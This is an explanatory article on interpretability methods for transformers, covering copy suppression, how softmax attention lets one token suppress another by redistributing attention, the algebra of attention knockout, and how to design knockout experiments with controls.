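# Testing whether one token suppresses another by drawing attention away from it: attention knockout and attention-pattern patching

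## How an attention head works and two ways a token can suppress another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. Information passes between positions through attention heads, small units that each take a weighted average over the current token and the tokens before it. The weights sum to one, so a token that receives a large weight leaves less for the others. It can therefore weaken another token's influence on the prediction without adding anything that opposes that influence.

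Attention knockout and attention-pattern patching test whether one token suppresses another by drawing attention away from it in a given model on a given text. Knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens. Pattern patching replaces a head's attention weights with those from another run of the model. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts compute its outputs. Researchers need these experiments because many standard methods of assigning credit inside a transformer hold the attention weights fixed, so a token gets no credit for drawing attention away from another.

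### One head, step by step

Each position in the text has a vector called its residual stream, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the model's running state for that token. Every layer adds its results to this vector. A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and usually a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately.

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j as it enters a layer. A head at position i then does the following:

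1. It multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key. Only positions up to and including i take part, since the architecture hides later ones.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the key's length. The result is the attention score s_j.
3. It passes the scores through a softmax, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k). The resulting weights are positive and sum to one, and together they form the attention pattern for that query.
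4. It multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value vector v_j.
5. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights: o = Σ a_j v_j.
6. It multiplies o by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

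Steps 1 to 3 determine where a head reads from, and steps 4 to 6 determine what it moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two operations are separable, and named the first the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. A query-key edge is the link through which one position can read another in one head of one layer.

The softmax makes the attention weights on all edges that share a query sum to one. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out, a head therefore cannot lower all these weights at once, even when no token warrants much attention. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the surplus attention often collects on a few tokens, typically the first ones.

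Because o is a sum over tokens, the head's effect on any candidate answer's logit is a sum too. Let u be the answer's row in the unembedding matrix, and let c_j be the dot product of u with W_O v_j, which is what token j would add to the logit if it received all of the head's attention. Token j contributes a_j c_j, and the whole head contributes Σ a_j c_j. This sum leaves out a normalization step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. It also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, though later layers may use the head's output too.

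### Changing a run and measuring the result

The products a_j c_j describe a completed run. To learn what the output depends on, researchers change something inside the model and let the rest of the computation proceed. In activation patching, they save an internal activation from one run and insert it into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves an activation from the Louvre run, uses it to overwrite the matching activation in the Colosseum run, and observes how far the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris".

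The clean run uses the original text, and the altered run, called the corrupted run in much of the literature, uses the changed text. Patching an activation from the clean run into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore a behaviour. Patching from the altered run into the clean run tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. For example, if either of two components would suffice alone, corrupting only one of them changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends pairs of inputs that differ in one controlled respect, since a patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference.

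Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting it with zeros or its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both kinds of ablation tend to push a model further from its ordinary states than patching does.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another. A standard test case is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Changes that raise or lower both logits equally don't affect the difference. But a rise in "Mary" and an equal fall in "John" affect it in the same way, so the logit difference alone doesn't show which name was suppressed.

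Ablations can also understate a component's importance, because later components sometimes make up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this self-repair recovers about 70 percent of the missing effect. A claim that one token suppresses another is a claim about an interaction, which patching one site at a time generally cannot test. For example, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that moves a logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head had changed. Answering this requires runs in which the earlier head changes while the experimenter sets the later head's output. When they carried out those runs for one pair of heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small, the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size. The single-site measurement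 therefore carried over for that pair, but single-site patching could not have shown that it did.

### Suppression by negative output

In the better-documented form of suppression, a head attends to a token and lowers that token's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that this is the main role of L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", and its output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the notation above, with "love" as the candidate answer, a_j is large and c_j is negative.

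Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, a token is among the ten whose logits fall most when the head attends to it. When the researchers built the query from a predicted token, that same token received the highest attention score for 95.72 percent of the vocabulary. These figures describe an idealized head that processes one token at a time, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the actual head on ordinary web text. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. The reduced head kept 76.9 percent of the original's effect.

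Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed such heads through training in Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints, using the indirect-object task. Early in training, these models favour the repeated name for a time. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher logit on only 31.7 percent of prompts. In the final checkpoint of each model size, the researchers selected the head that most reduced the preference for the correct name when its output was replaced by its average. They then traced that head back through earlier checkpoints.

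| Pythia model | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name, worst checkpoint → end | Head's direct effect on that name's logit, worst checkpoint → end | Fall in final logit difference when the head's output is replaced | Share of the early-to-final gap closed by transplanting the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.0088 → 0.934 | −0.034 → −6.22 | 2.66 | 35.3% |
| 410M | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.005 → −2.10 | 1.76 | 67.9% |
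| 1B | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.025 → −7.27 | 1.59 | 40.5% |

For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's parameters into the worst early checkpoint and changed nothing else. At 160M, this raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849. Other components also contribute, since the final models still chose the correct name on 78 to 99 percent of prompts after the researchers replaced the head's output.

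The intermediate checkpoints show that attention and written effect can develop separately. One thousand steps after its worst point, the 160M head's attention to the repeated name was already 0.849, but its direct effect was only −1.338. Attention had little room left to grow, while the effect more than quadrupled by the end of training. At 410M, attention reached 0.722 at the next measured checkpoint and later fell to 0.336, while the effect strengthened from −0.246 to −2.10. Most of the later growth must therefore have come from what the head wrote, c_j, rather than from its attention, so an attention weight alone is a poor gauge of how strongly a head suppresses a token.

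### Suppression by redistribution

A token (the target) can also lose influence because another token (the competitor) draws attention that the target would otherwise receive. This can happen even if neither token has a negative value.

Suppose a head reads three tokens in two prompts that differ only in the competitor. The target's value favours the answer, with c = 4, and the other two values do not affect it. The competitor matches the query better in the second prompt, so its score is 3 there instead of 0.

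| Token | c_j | First prompt: score | Weight | Contribution | Second prompt: score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 2 | 0.787 | 3.15 | 2 | 0.259 | 1.04 |
| Competitor | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 3 | 0.705 | 0 |
| Other token | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |

The answer's logit falls by 2.11 although the target's score and value are the same in both prompts. The table contains no negative numbers.

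When a competitor C's score rises slightly, the derivative of the softmax gives the rate at which a target T loses attention: ∂a_T/∂s_C = −a_T a_C. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the softmax derivative to account for competition between positions. The loss is greatest when each token holds half the attention and is close to zero when either holds very little.

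*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) relies on the same arithmetic when it calls a head's attention a zero-sum resource and argues that a token with unusual typography deprives the surrounding text of attention. The softmax does guarantee that when one token's score rises and the other scores stay fixed, the other tokens lose weight. The effect on the answer's logit depends on the values of the tokens that lose weight. If the target's c had been negative, the same loss of attention would have raised the logit. An attention pattern from one run, with a heavy weight on the competitor and a light one on the target, does not establish redistribution either. If the target's score had been −3 instead of 2, it would have held about 2 percent of the attention even in the first prompt, and the competitor would have had almost nothing to take.

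The distinction matters to researchers who study competing processes inside a model, such as one that promotes a name because the text repeats it and another that promotes the name that correctly completes the sentence. When one process wins, they want to know what happened to the other. If a later head wrote against the losing answer, it cancelled what the losing process had contributed, so removing that head should bring the answer back. Under redistribution, little of the target's content reached the position, so there is no opposing output to remove, and an experimenter has to change the attention pattern to restore that content.

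### What a frozen pattern leaves out

Elhage and colleagues described a thought experiment that underlies many attribution methods. In it, the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. In a model with only attention layers, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so each logit is the sum of a definite contribution from each token.

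Under such a frozen pattern, copy suppression is easy to find because "Love" receives a large weight and has a negative projected value, so their product is a negative contribution. In the second prompt of the three-token example, the same calculation gives the target a contribution of +1.04 and the competitor exactly zero. It does not show that the target would have contributed 3.15 if the competitor's score had stayed at 0.

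The missing term is the derivative of the head's total contribution to the answer, L = Σ a_j c_j, with respect to the competitor's score s_C. Applying the softmax derivative to every weight in the sum gives ∂L/∂s_C = a_C (c_C − L). Freezing the attention pattern makes this term zero because the weights no longer respond to the scores. In the example, the term is 0.705 × (0 − 1.04), or about −0.73 logits per unit of score. It is negative whenever c_C is below L, even if c_C is positive. If c_C were 0.5, the frozen-pattern calculation would give the competitor a contribution of +0.35, but any further increase in its score would still lower the answer's logit.

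Even for copy suppression, an analysis that freezes the attention pattern captures only what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues found that on the indirect-object task, the negative heads attend more to a name when earlier heads have already promoted it. That influence runs through the query, so freezing the pattern hides what triggered the suppression. McDougall and colleagues also warn that attribution methods can miss negative heads if they count only components that help produce the right answer. This can happen whether or not the patterns are frozen.

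Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that their own attribution graphs did not explain why heads attend where they do. These graphs map how features inside a model influence one another while the attention patterns stay fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why any head had attended there. To address this, they break each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. This explains each score separately, but an attention weight depends on all the scores for the same query. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to others, and that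 they had to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

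## What a redistribution claim predicts

To test the claim that a competitor C draws attention away from a target T, an experimenter first has to fix the text, the query position and the head or heads involved. Five predictions then follow:

1. C holds a substantial share of the attention at that position.
2. The head would read T if C did not hold this attention, because T's score is high compared with those of the other tokens.
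3. Removing C raises T's weight.
4. The output moves accordingly. If T's value favours an answer, that answer's logit rises.
5. The effect does not need C's own value, so it would remain even if C contributed nothing to the output.

These predictions differ in how much they can establish, because the algebra of a single block gives the size of both the rise in T's weight and the resulting change in the head's output.

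### Blocking one key

In attention knockout, an experimenter blocks key j by setting its score s_j to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes exp(s_j) zero and leaves the other exponentials as they were. Let Z be the original sum of the exponentials. Since a_j = exp(s_j) / Z, the sum loses a_j Z and becomes (1 − a_j) Z. Each remaining weight therefore becomes

a_k′ = a_k / (1 − a_j).

Renormalization multiplies all the surviving weights by the same factor, so a token that had twice the weight of another still has twice its weight.

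Now let v̄ be the weighted mean of the other tokens' values, v̄ = Σ_{k≠j} a_k v_k / (1 − a_j). Before the block, the head's output is o = a_j v_j + (1 − a_j) v̄. After it, the output is simply v̄. The difference is

Δo = v̄ − o = a_j (v̄ − v_j).

The same formula, with each value vector v replaced by its effect c on an answer's logit, gives the change in the head's direct effect on that logit.

Much of the recent work on this rule comes from engineers trying to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and deleting a token from the cache blocks it for every later query. *CAOTE* (2025) derives the size of the resulting change in a head's output and uses it to choose which tokens to delete. *PeekKV* (2026) and *DropKV* (2026) give the change itself as a_j / (1 − a_j) × (o − v_j). This is the same as a_j(v̄ − v_j), because o − v_j = (1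 − a_j)(v̄ − v_j). *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token matters only if it receives appreciable attention and its value differs from the head's current output. A competitor whose value is zero can meet both conditions, provided the rest of the output is not zero.

The rule is exact for one head whose queries, keys and values stay fixed.

### Lost content and freed attention

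Multiplying out the rule gives two terms:

Δo = −a_j v_j + a_j v̄.

The first term is the lost content, which the head no longer reads from token j. The second is the effect of j's freed attention weight, which the other tokens now share in proportion to their existing weights. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split for models that process images and text, when estimating the effect of blocking a head's attention to part of an image.

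A frozen-pattern attribution credits token j with a_j v_j, so it captures only the lost content.

Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, compare the size of this credit with that of the full change. A token's direct contribution has length a_j‖v_j‖, while deleting the token changes the output by a_j‖v_j − v̄‖, where v̄ is the other tokens' mean value. They show that the two lengths differ by at most a_j‖v̄‖, so the lengths nearly agree when v̄ is small. Otherwise, the two measures may rank tokens differently. A competitor with a value of zero produces the largest gap the bound allows, because its direct contribution is zero but deleting it changes the output by a_j‖v̄‖.

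Suppose a head gives T an attention weight of 0.2, C a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.1. B is an attention sink, a token that receives attention but has a value close to zero. Per unit of weight, T adds 4 to the answer's logit, and C and B add nothing. The head therefore adds 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the logit, and C's frozen-pattern credit is zero.

If the experimenter blocks C, T's weight becomes 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667 and B's becomes 0.333. The contribution rises to 2.67 logits, and all of the increase (0.7 × 2.67 = 1.87) comes from freed attention. The table repeats the calculation with different effects for C.

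| C's effect if it held all the attention | Output before | C's frozen-pattern credit | Change from lost content | Change from freed attention | Output after blocking C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | +1.87 | 2.67 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.70 | +0.70 | +1.87 | 2.67 |
| +2 | 2.20 | +1.40 | −1.40 | +1.87 | 2.67 |
| +4 | 3.60 | +2.80 | −2.80 | +1.87 | 2.67 |

When C's effect is −1, it suppresses the answer through both its negative output and redistribution. Blocking C raises the logit by 2.57, but the frozen-pattern credit accounts for only 0.70 of that, or 27 percent. Value zeroing, which sets C's value vector to zero but leaves the attention pattern unchanged, would also raise the logit by 0.70.

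When C's effect is +2, its frozen-pattern credit is +1.40 logits, but removing C raises the answer's logit by 0.47. C helps the answer on balance only if its effect exceeds 2.67, the weighted mean effect of the other tokens.

The division into two terms depends on what counts as a value of zero. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) shows that adding the same vector to every token's value changes the error from deleting tokens without renormalizing the weights, but not the error from deleting them with renormalization. For the same reason, it changes the lost content and the freed-attention term by opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same. If each effect in the first row rises by 1, C's credit goes from 0 to +0.70. The lost content becomes −0.70 and the freed-attention term +2.57, but the total is still +1.87.

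In a real model, value vectors may share a component that favours one answer whichever token the head reads. C can then have a nonzero frozen-pattern credit even if it contributes only what the other tokens do. The difference v̄ − v_j avoids this problem because the shared component cancels.

### Which predictions can fail

The original attention pattern is enough to calculate how blocking C in one head changes T's weight there. The weight rises by a_C a_T / (1 − a_C), which is positive whenever both tokens hold some attention, so observing the rise adds no new information. A rise is informative if the experimenter instead deletes C from the text or blocks it in an earlier layer, because the later scores can then change too.

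A more useful number is a_T / (1 − a_C), T's share of the attention that C does not hold. It equals both T's weight after the block and the fraction of the freed attention that goes to T. In the example it is two thirds. If T instead held 0.02 and the sink 0.28, C would still hold 0.7, but blocking it would raise T's weight only to 0.067 and the answer's logit from 0.08 to 0.27. The other 93 percent of the freed attention would go to the sink. The head would therefore attend mostly to T after the block in the first case but not in the second, even though C's weight is the same in both.

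Blocking C also leaves the ratio of T's weight to B's unchanged. If that ratio differs between two runs, T's or B's score has changed too, and T may have lost attention because its own score fell.

A rise in the answer's logit does not show that T caused it, because v̄ averages over all the surviving tokens. T's part of the freed-attention term is a_C × a_T / (1 − a_C) × c_T, which accounts for the whole 1.87 in the first row of the table. If B had the effect of 4 and T had none, blocking C would still more than triple T's weight and raise the logit from 0.40 to 1.33, but the increase would come entirely from B.

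The output can also stay the same when attention moves. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Blocking either of the first two tokens gives the other all the attention, so the output remains 1, an effect the paper calls attention self-repair. The output changes only when both are blocked.

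In that example, each of the two tokens takes attention that the other would otherwise receive. Blocking one doubles the other's contribution from 0.5 to 1, which exactly replaces what the head lost. Redistribution can therefore occur without changing the logit. An unchanged logit does show that the blocked token was not lowering the head's total support for the answer, which is usually what researchers want to know.

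The competitor may also be a large group of tokens, none of which holds much attention. For a group, the rule uses the group's total weight in place of a_j and its weighted mean value in place of v_j. Mudarisov and colleagues studied such a case in question answering. They kept one supporting fact fixed and increased the surrounding background text from none to about 4,000 tokens. As the background grew, the fact's tokens received less attention and fell in the ranking of attended tokens, and the average loss on the answer rose, in all four models they tested.

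An individual background token became less likely to outrank a token from the fact, but there were so many more background tokens that the number outranking the fact still rose. A researcher who looked for one dominant competitor could therefore have missed the competition. Redistribution by a group would produce these results, but the experiment does not isolate it, because adding text can also change the fact's scores by changing the model's queries and the fact's own keys.

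### Small changes and saturated attention

A block is the largest possible reduction in a token's score. For a very small change, the earlier derivative for an answer's logit carries over to the head's whole output:

∂o/∂s_j = a_j (v_j − o).

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression to trace influence back through a head's queries and keys. The path through the values is linear once the attention weights are fixed, so it doesn't require this expression.

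The derivative of the output with respect to a reduction in the score is (1 − a_j) times the effect of a full block, because o − v_j = (1 − a_j)(v̄ − v_j). In the first row of the table, this derivative for C is 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 logits per unit of score.

This factor makes the derivative misleading when one token holds nearly all the attention (saturation). Suppose C holds 0.99 and the other two tokens divide the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as before. The head then contributes only 0.027 logits to the answer. Fully blocking C still raises this to 2.67, but the derivative is about 0.026 logits per unit of C's score, a hundredth of the block's effect. Lowering C's score by 4.6 units would cut its weight to one half and raise the answer's logit by 1.31, while extrapolating from the derivative gives a rise of only 0.12.

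The derivative is therefore smallest where the competitor has taken the most attention. *Echo* (2026) proves a related result, that highly concentrated attention suppresses the gradient reaching the query.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this causes errors in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many activation patches at once. In Pythia-12B, the method gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects when patched individually. For many of these, the patch changed the attention weights considerably, which suggests that saturation was the cause. They removed many of the errors by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

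Calculating the effect of blocking a token fully avoids the problem of saturation, but not the problem of duplicate values. Edin and colleagues write the derivative as a_j Σ a_k (g_j − g_k), where g_k is the rate at which the output logit rises with token k's weight. If all the heavily attended tokens have similar g, every term is small, because either a_k or g_j − g_k is close to zero. Blocking just one of these tokens would also have little effect. To detect the tokens' joint importance, they recompute the softmax at a higher temperature when they calculate gradients. This flattens the attention weights, so tokens with different values count for more.

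### The rule in real models

Freed attention spreads in exact proportion to the existing weights only if the other scores stay fixed. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, examined a case where this holds only approximately. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text, and 1,000 images, each divided into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. They made small pixel changes within the tenth of each image's patches that received the most attention, then compared the attention maps from before and after. Each map was an average over the heads of one layer.

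| Region | Mean attention per patch before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attended 10% (altered) | 0.00684 | 0.00345 | −50% |
| Next 10% | 0.00174 | 0.00249 | +43% |
| Remaining 80% | 0.00111 | 0.00142 | +27% |

Both unaltered regions gained attention, and the one that started with more attention per patch also gained more per patch. But if the gains had been strictly proportional to the starting attention, both regions would have gained the same percentage, about 32 percent given these figures and region sizes. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly but its size only roughly.

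Across individual regions, a region's original attention had a correlation of 0.409 with its gain, so it explained about 17 percent of the variation in gain. As a control, Kwak and colleagues altered randomly chosen regions and found no correlation. The most attended region could lose attention in the control too, so its loss alone does not determine where the attention goes.

Kwak and colleagues report that scores outside the altered region also changed, which violates the condition for exact proportionality. Averaging over heads may also contribute to the mismatch. The rule applies within each head, and heads that had attended most to the altered region had more attention to redistribute. Patches that those heads also attended to would gain more than the average map predicts.

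Agreement is much closer when researchers block the edges themselves. Wahba and colleagues tested their formula on 924 to 1,137 words in each of six models that read images and text. For each word, they took one head at a time and blocked its attention to the image patches that, by their estimate, supported the word. They then recomputed that layer and measured the drop in the word's logit as read from the layer's output. The formula's ranking of the heads almost exactly matched their ranking by measured drop, with a median rank correlation of 0.9994 to 0.9999 across the models.

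The formula uses exact attention weights and approximates only the response of the layer's logit to them, which it estimates linearly, so the test shows that this estimate is good enough to rank heads within a layer. The test does not show how much of each drop came from freed attention, because Wahba and colleagues compared only the sum of the two terms with the measurements.

The close agreement also concerns effects within the layer where the block is applied. Wahba and colleagues use the highest-ranked heads to draw heatmaps of the objects that words name. Ranking the heads by the measured drop in the layer's logit, instead of by the formula, changed the maps' average overlap with the objects by only 0.06 percentage points. When they ranked the heads by the drop in the word's final log-probability, the overlap fell by 7.78 points. A head's effect within its own layer can thus be a poor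 guide to its effect on the model's answer. To measure the effect on the answer, an experimenter has to run the remaining layers with the block in place.

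## Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Running a whole model with some attention edges blocked takes only a few lines of code. Choosing which edges to block is harder, as is interpreting an effect or the lack of one.

### The procedure

To test whether a competitor C draws attention away from a target T, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Choose the query positions. These are the positions at which a head would read T. The usual choice is the last token, where the model predicts the answer, but T's content may first pass to an earlier position.
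2. Choose the key positions. These should include every token of C, because a token left readable takes a share of the freed attention.
3. Choose the heads and layers.
4. Run the model unchanged, and record the logit difference and T's attention weights at the query positions.
5. Run it again on the same text, adding minus infinity to the scores on the chosen edges before each softmax.
6. Compare the two answers and the attention T received in each run.

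In pseudocode:

```
def block(scores, layer, head):            # runs just before each softmax
    if layer in LAYERS and head in HEADS:
        scores[QUERIES, KEYS] = -infinity  # every chosen query-key pair
    return scores

clean   = run(model, text)
blocked = run(model, text, before_softmax=block)

answer_change = blocked.logit_diff - clean.logit_diff
target_change = (blocked.attention[:, :, QUERIES, TARGET]
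                 - clean.attention[:, :, QUERIES, TARGET])
```

Each query needs at least one unblocked key, or the softmax divides zero by zero. The first blocked layer can be used to check the code, because its inputs are unchanged and the remaining attention weights must therefore follow the renormalization rule exactly. In later layers the queries have changed too, so departures from the rule are part of the result.

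Researchers often have to replace a model's attention code to access its attention scores. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) first confirmed that its replacement code, with no attention blocked, reproduced the original model's logits to within 0.00006 on 48 inputs.

### The founding experiment

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this form of attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model retrieves a fact. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the model should continue with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They kept only the queries each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

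For each layer, they blocked the last position's attention to all subject tokens, in every head across a window of layers around it (nine layers in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. They repeated the test separately for the last position's attention to the non-subject tokens and to itself.

Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position takes in the relation first and then the subject. In a follow-up on GPT-2, they left only one subject token readable at a time. When it was the last subject token, the model usually kept its prediction. When that token was blocked, the answer's probability typically fell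 by 50 to 100 percent.

Geva and colleagues also found that blocking the first token of the text hurt the prediction whatever that token was, which they attribute to a positional bias in GPT-like models. When they repeated the main experiment without blocking the first token, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject tokens shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5.

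Freed attention is a plausible explanation for this. The first token is often an attention sink, so blocking it removes little content but frees a lot of attention weight for other tokens. The gap between 60 and 40 percent isn't a clean measure of this effect, because the first token is part of the subject in some queries. Still, blocking the first token along with the words under study may produce a large effect that has little to do with what those words mean.

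### Choosing layers, heads, timing and examples

Blocking attention in a single layer is the most specific test, but also the most likely to show no effect. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the non-subject tokens caused no significant change in single layers but a large change in nine-layer windows. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. They tried windows of up to 21 layers and found larger drops as the window grew. They expected this, because a model that loses enough edges can no longer relate the words of its input to one another. A drop from a very wide window therefore shows that attention matters, but not much about where.

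Sweeping a moderate window through the whole model is safer than guessing which layers to block. Khan and colleagues predicted in advance that their model would read the names of answer options in the first third of its 28 layers, but the sweep found the effect in layers 14 to 19. Locations also don't carry over reliably between architectures. Geva and colleagues found that early multilayer perceptrons contribute most to gathering facts about a subject at its last token. In Qwen-based models, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than the perceptrons at that position. Blocking only the upper layers of these models could miss the stage at which a competing token interferes.

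Most studies block every head in a layer, since several heads may carry the same information. This is a good first test of a redistribution claim, but it isn't sufficient, because the effect may come from heads that would never have attended to T. The experimenter can then narrow the block to heads in which C receives much of the attention and T receives most of the rest.

When the model writes more than one token, it matters whether the block covers queries in the prompt or only later ones. Blocking prompt queries changes the keys and values the model stores for later use, while blocking only later queries leaves them intact. The last prompt token belongs with the later queries, because the model predicts the first token of the reply at that position.

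*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of block in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 64-layer open model that reads images and text. The model counted objects in synthetic pictures. When it answered directly, blocking the question's attention to the image lowered accuracy if the block started below about layer 44, but blocking the answer positions' attention to the image had no observed effect. When the model reasoned step by step first, blocking the answer positions' attention also lowered accuracy, so testing only that block on direct answers would have missed both effects.

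Long replies also make the baseline less stable. On one set of pictures, the same knockout lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points under one batch setting and 28 under another, because the settings changed some of the step-by-step replies. Osaka and colleagues therefore ran every baseline and its knockout under the same settings.

The last choice is which examples to use. Like Geva's group, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, worked mainly with examples that their models already solved, because the effect of a block is hard to interpret when the original answer was wrong. This works for finding edges that the model needs, but it is poorly suited to testing a suppression claim. If C suppresses the right answer, the clearest cases may be those in which the model answers wrongly, and accuracy on a set of correctly answered examples cannot rise. A test of suppression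 should either leave the examples unfiltered by correctness, as Osaka and colleagues did, or report results separately for correctly and incorrectly answered examples. It should also include the logit difference, which can rise even when the answer is already correct.

### Control edges in the same layers

Blocking any attention edge disturbs the model, so the effect of blocking chosen edges needs to be compared with the effect of blocking others. Khan and colleagues included such controls in a study of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes each option's score at a marker token placed before it. Laya tends to follow the name even when the description contradicts it. To measure this tendency, Khan and colleagues paired each name with another option's description and counted how often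 the model picked the option with the correct name.

In one fine-tuned version, this happened on 66.9 percent of 320 questions. Blocking each marker's attention to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate to 16.2 percent. Khan and colleagues then blocked the marker's attention to other tokens in the same layers. The middle two columns below cover 160 questions in all, from two sets of answer options that they had not used to select components. The last column covers all 320 questions with the names in their original places.

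| Marker's attention blocked to | Follows the misplaced name | Follows the right description | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.3% |
| Its option's name | 19.4% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Its option's description | 90.6% | 3.8% | 88.4% |
| The text in question | 76.2% | 21.9% | 90.3% |
| The other options | 71.9% | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| The question | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.9% |

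Only the name and the description have much effect, and their effects oppose each other. The stable last column shows that the model can still do its task with the blocks in place. This is an easy test, though, because with the original names either source is enough to find the answer.

Blocking the question is a particularly useful control for freed attention because it releases more attention on average than blocking the name. Averaged over heads, markers give 27.4 percent of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and 12.3 percent to their own names in the six layers where the names receive most. Yet blocking the question did not change the rate of following the name by more than 2.8 points in any window. The large effect of blocking the name therefore does not come simply from releasing attention.

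Attention can still shift between the name and the description. Blocking the question doesn't change the ratio of a head's weights on the two, but blocking the name moves part of the name's weight to the description. An average head gives the name 12.3 percent of its attention, so blocking the name raises the other weights by a factor of only 1.14. But one head in layer 16 gives the name 74.8 percent, so its other weights would nearly quadruple.

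*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler control, a random span with the same number of tokens as the span under study. This guards against the objection that removing any tokens would have had the same effect. It does not match the amount of attention freed, because spans of equal length can receive very different amounts. A better control for a claim about redistribution is a token or group of tokens that receives about as much attention as C in the same heads.

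### What a positive result shows

If blocking C changes the answer and the controls do not, the answer depends on whether the blocked positions can read C in the blocked layers. The result does not show whether C mattered through its content or through the attention it held, because a knockout removes C's content and also releases its attention to other tokens. Geva and colleagues described value zeroing as having effectively the same blocking effect as knockout, but value zeroing does not release C's attention to other tokens.

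In the Laya study, Khan and colleagues also examined two versions fine-tuned partly on examples with altered or misplaced names, which taught them to rely on the descriptions. These versions followed the misplaced name on only 11.2 and 15.9 percent of the questions. When the researchers blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions, the rates rose to between 56 and 58 percent. The training had evidently left the pathway from the names intact.

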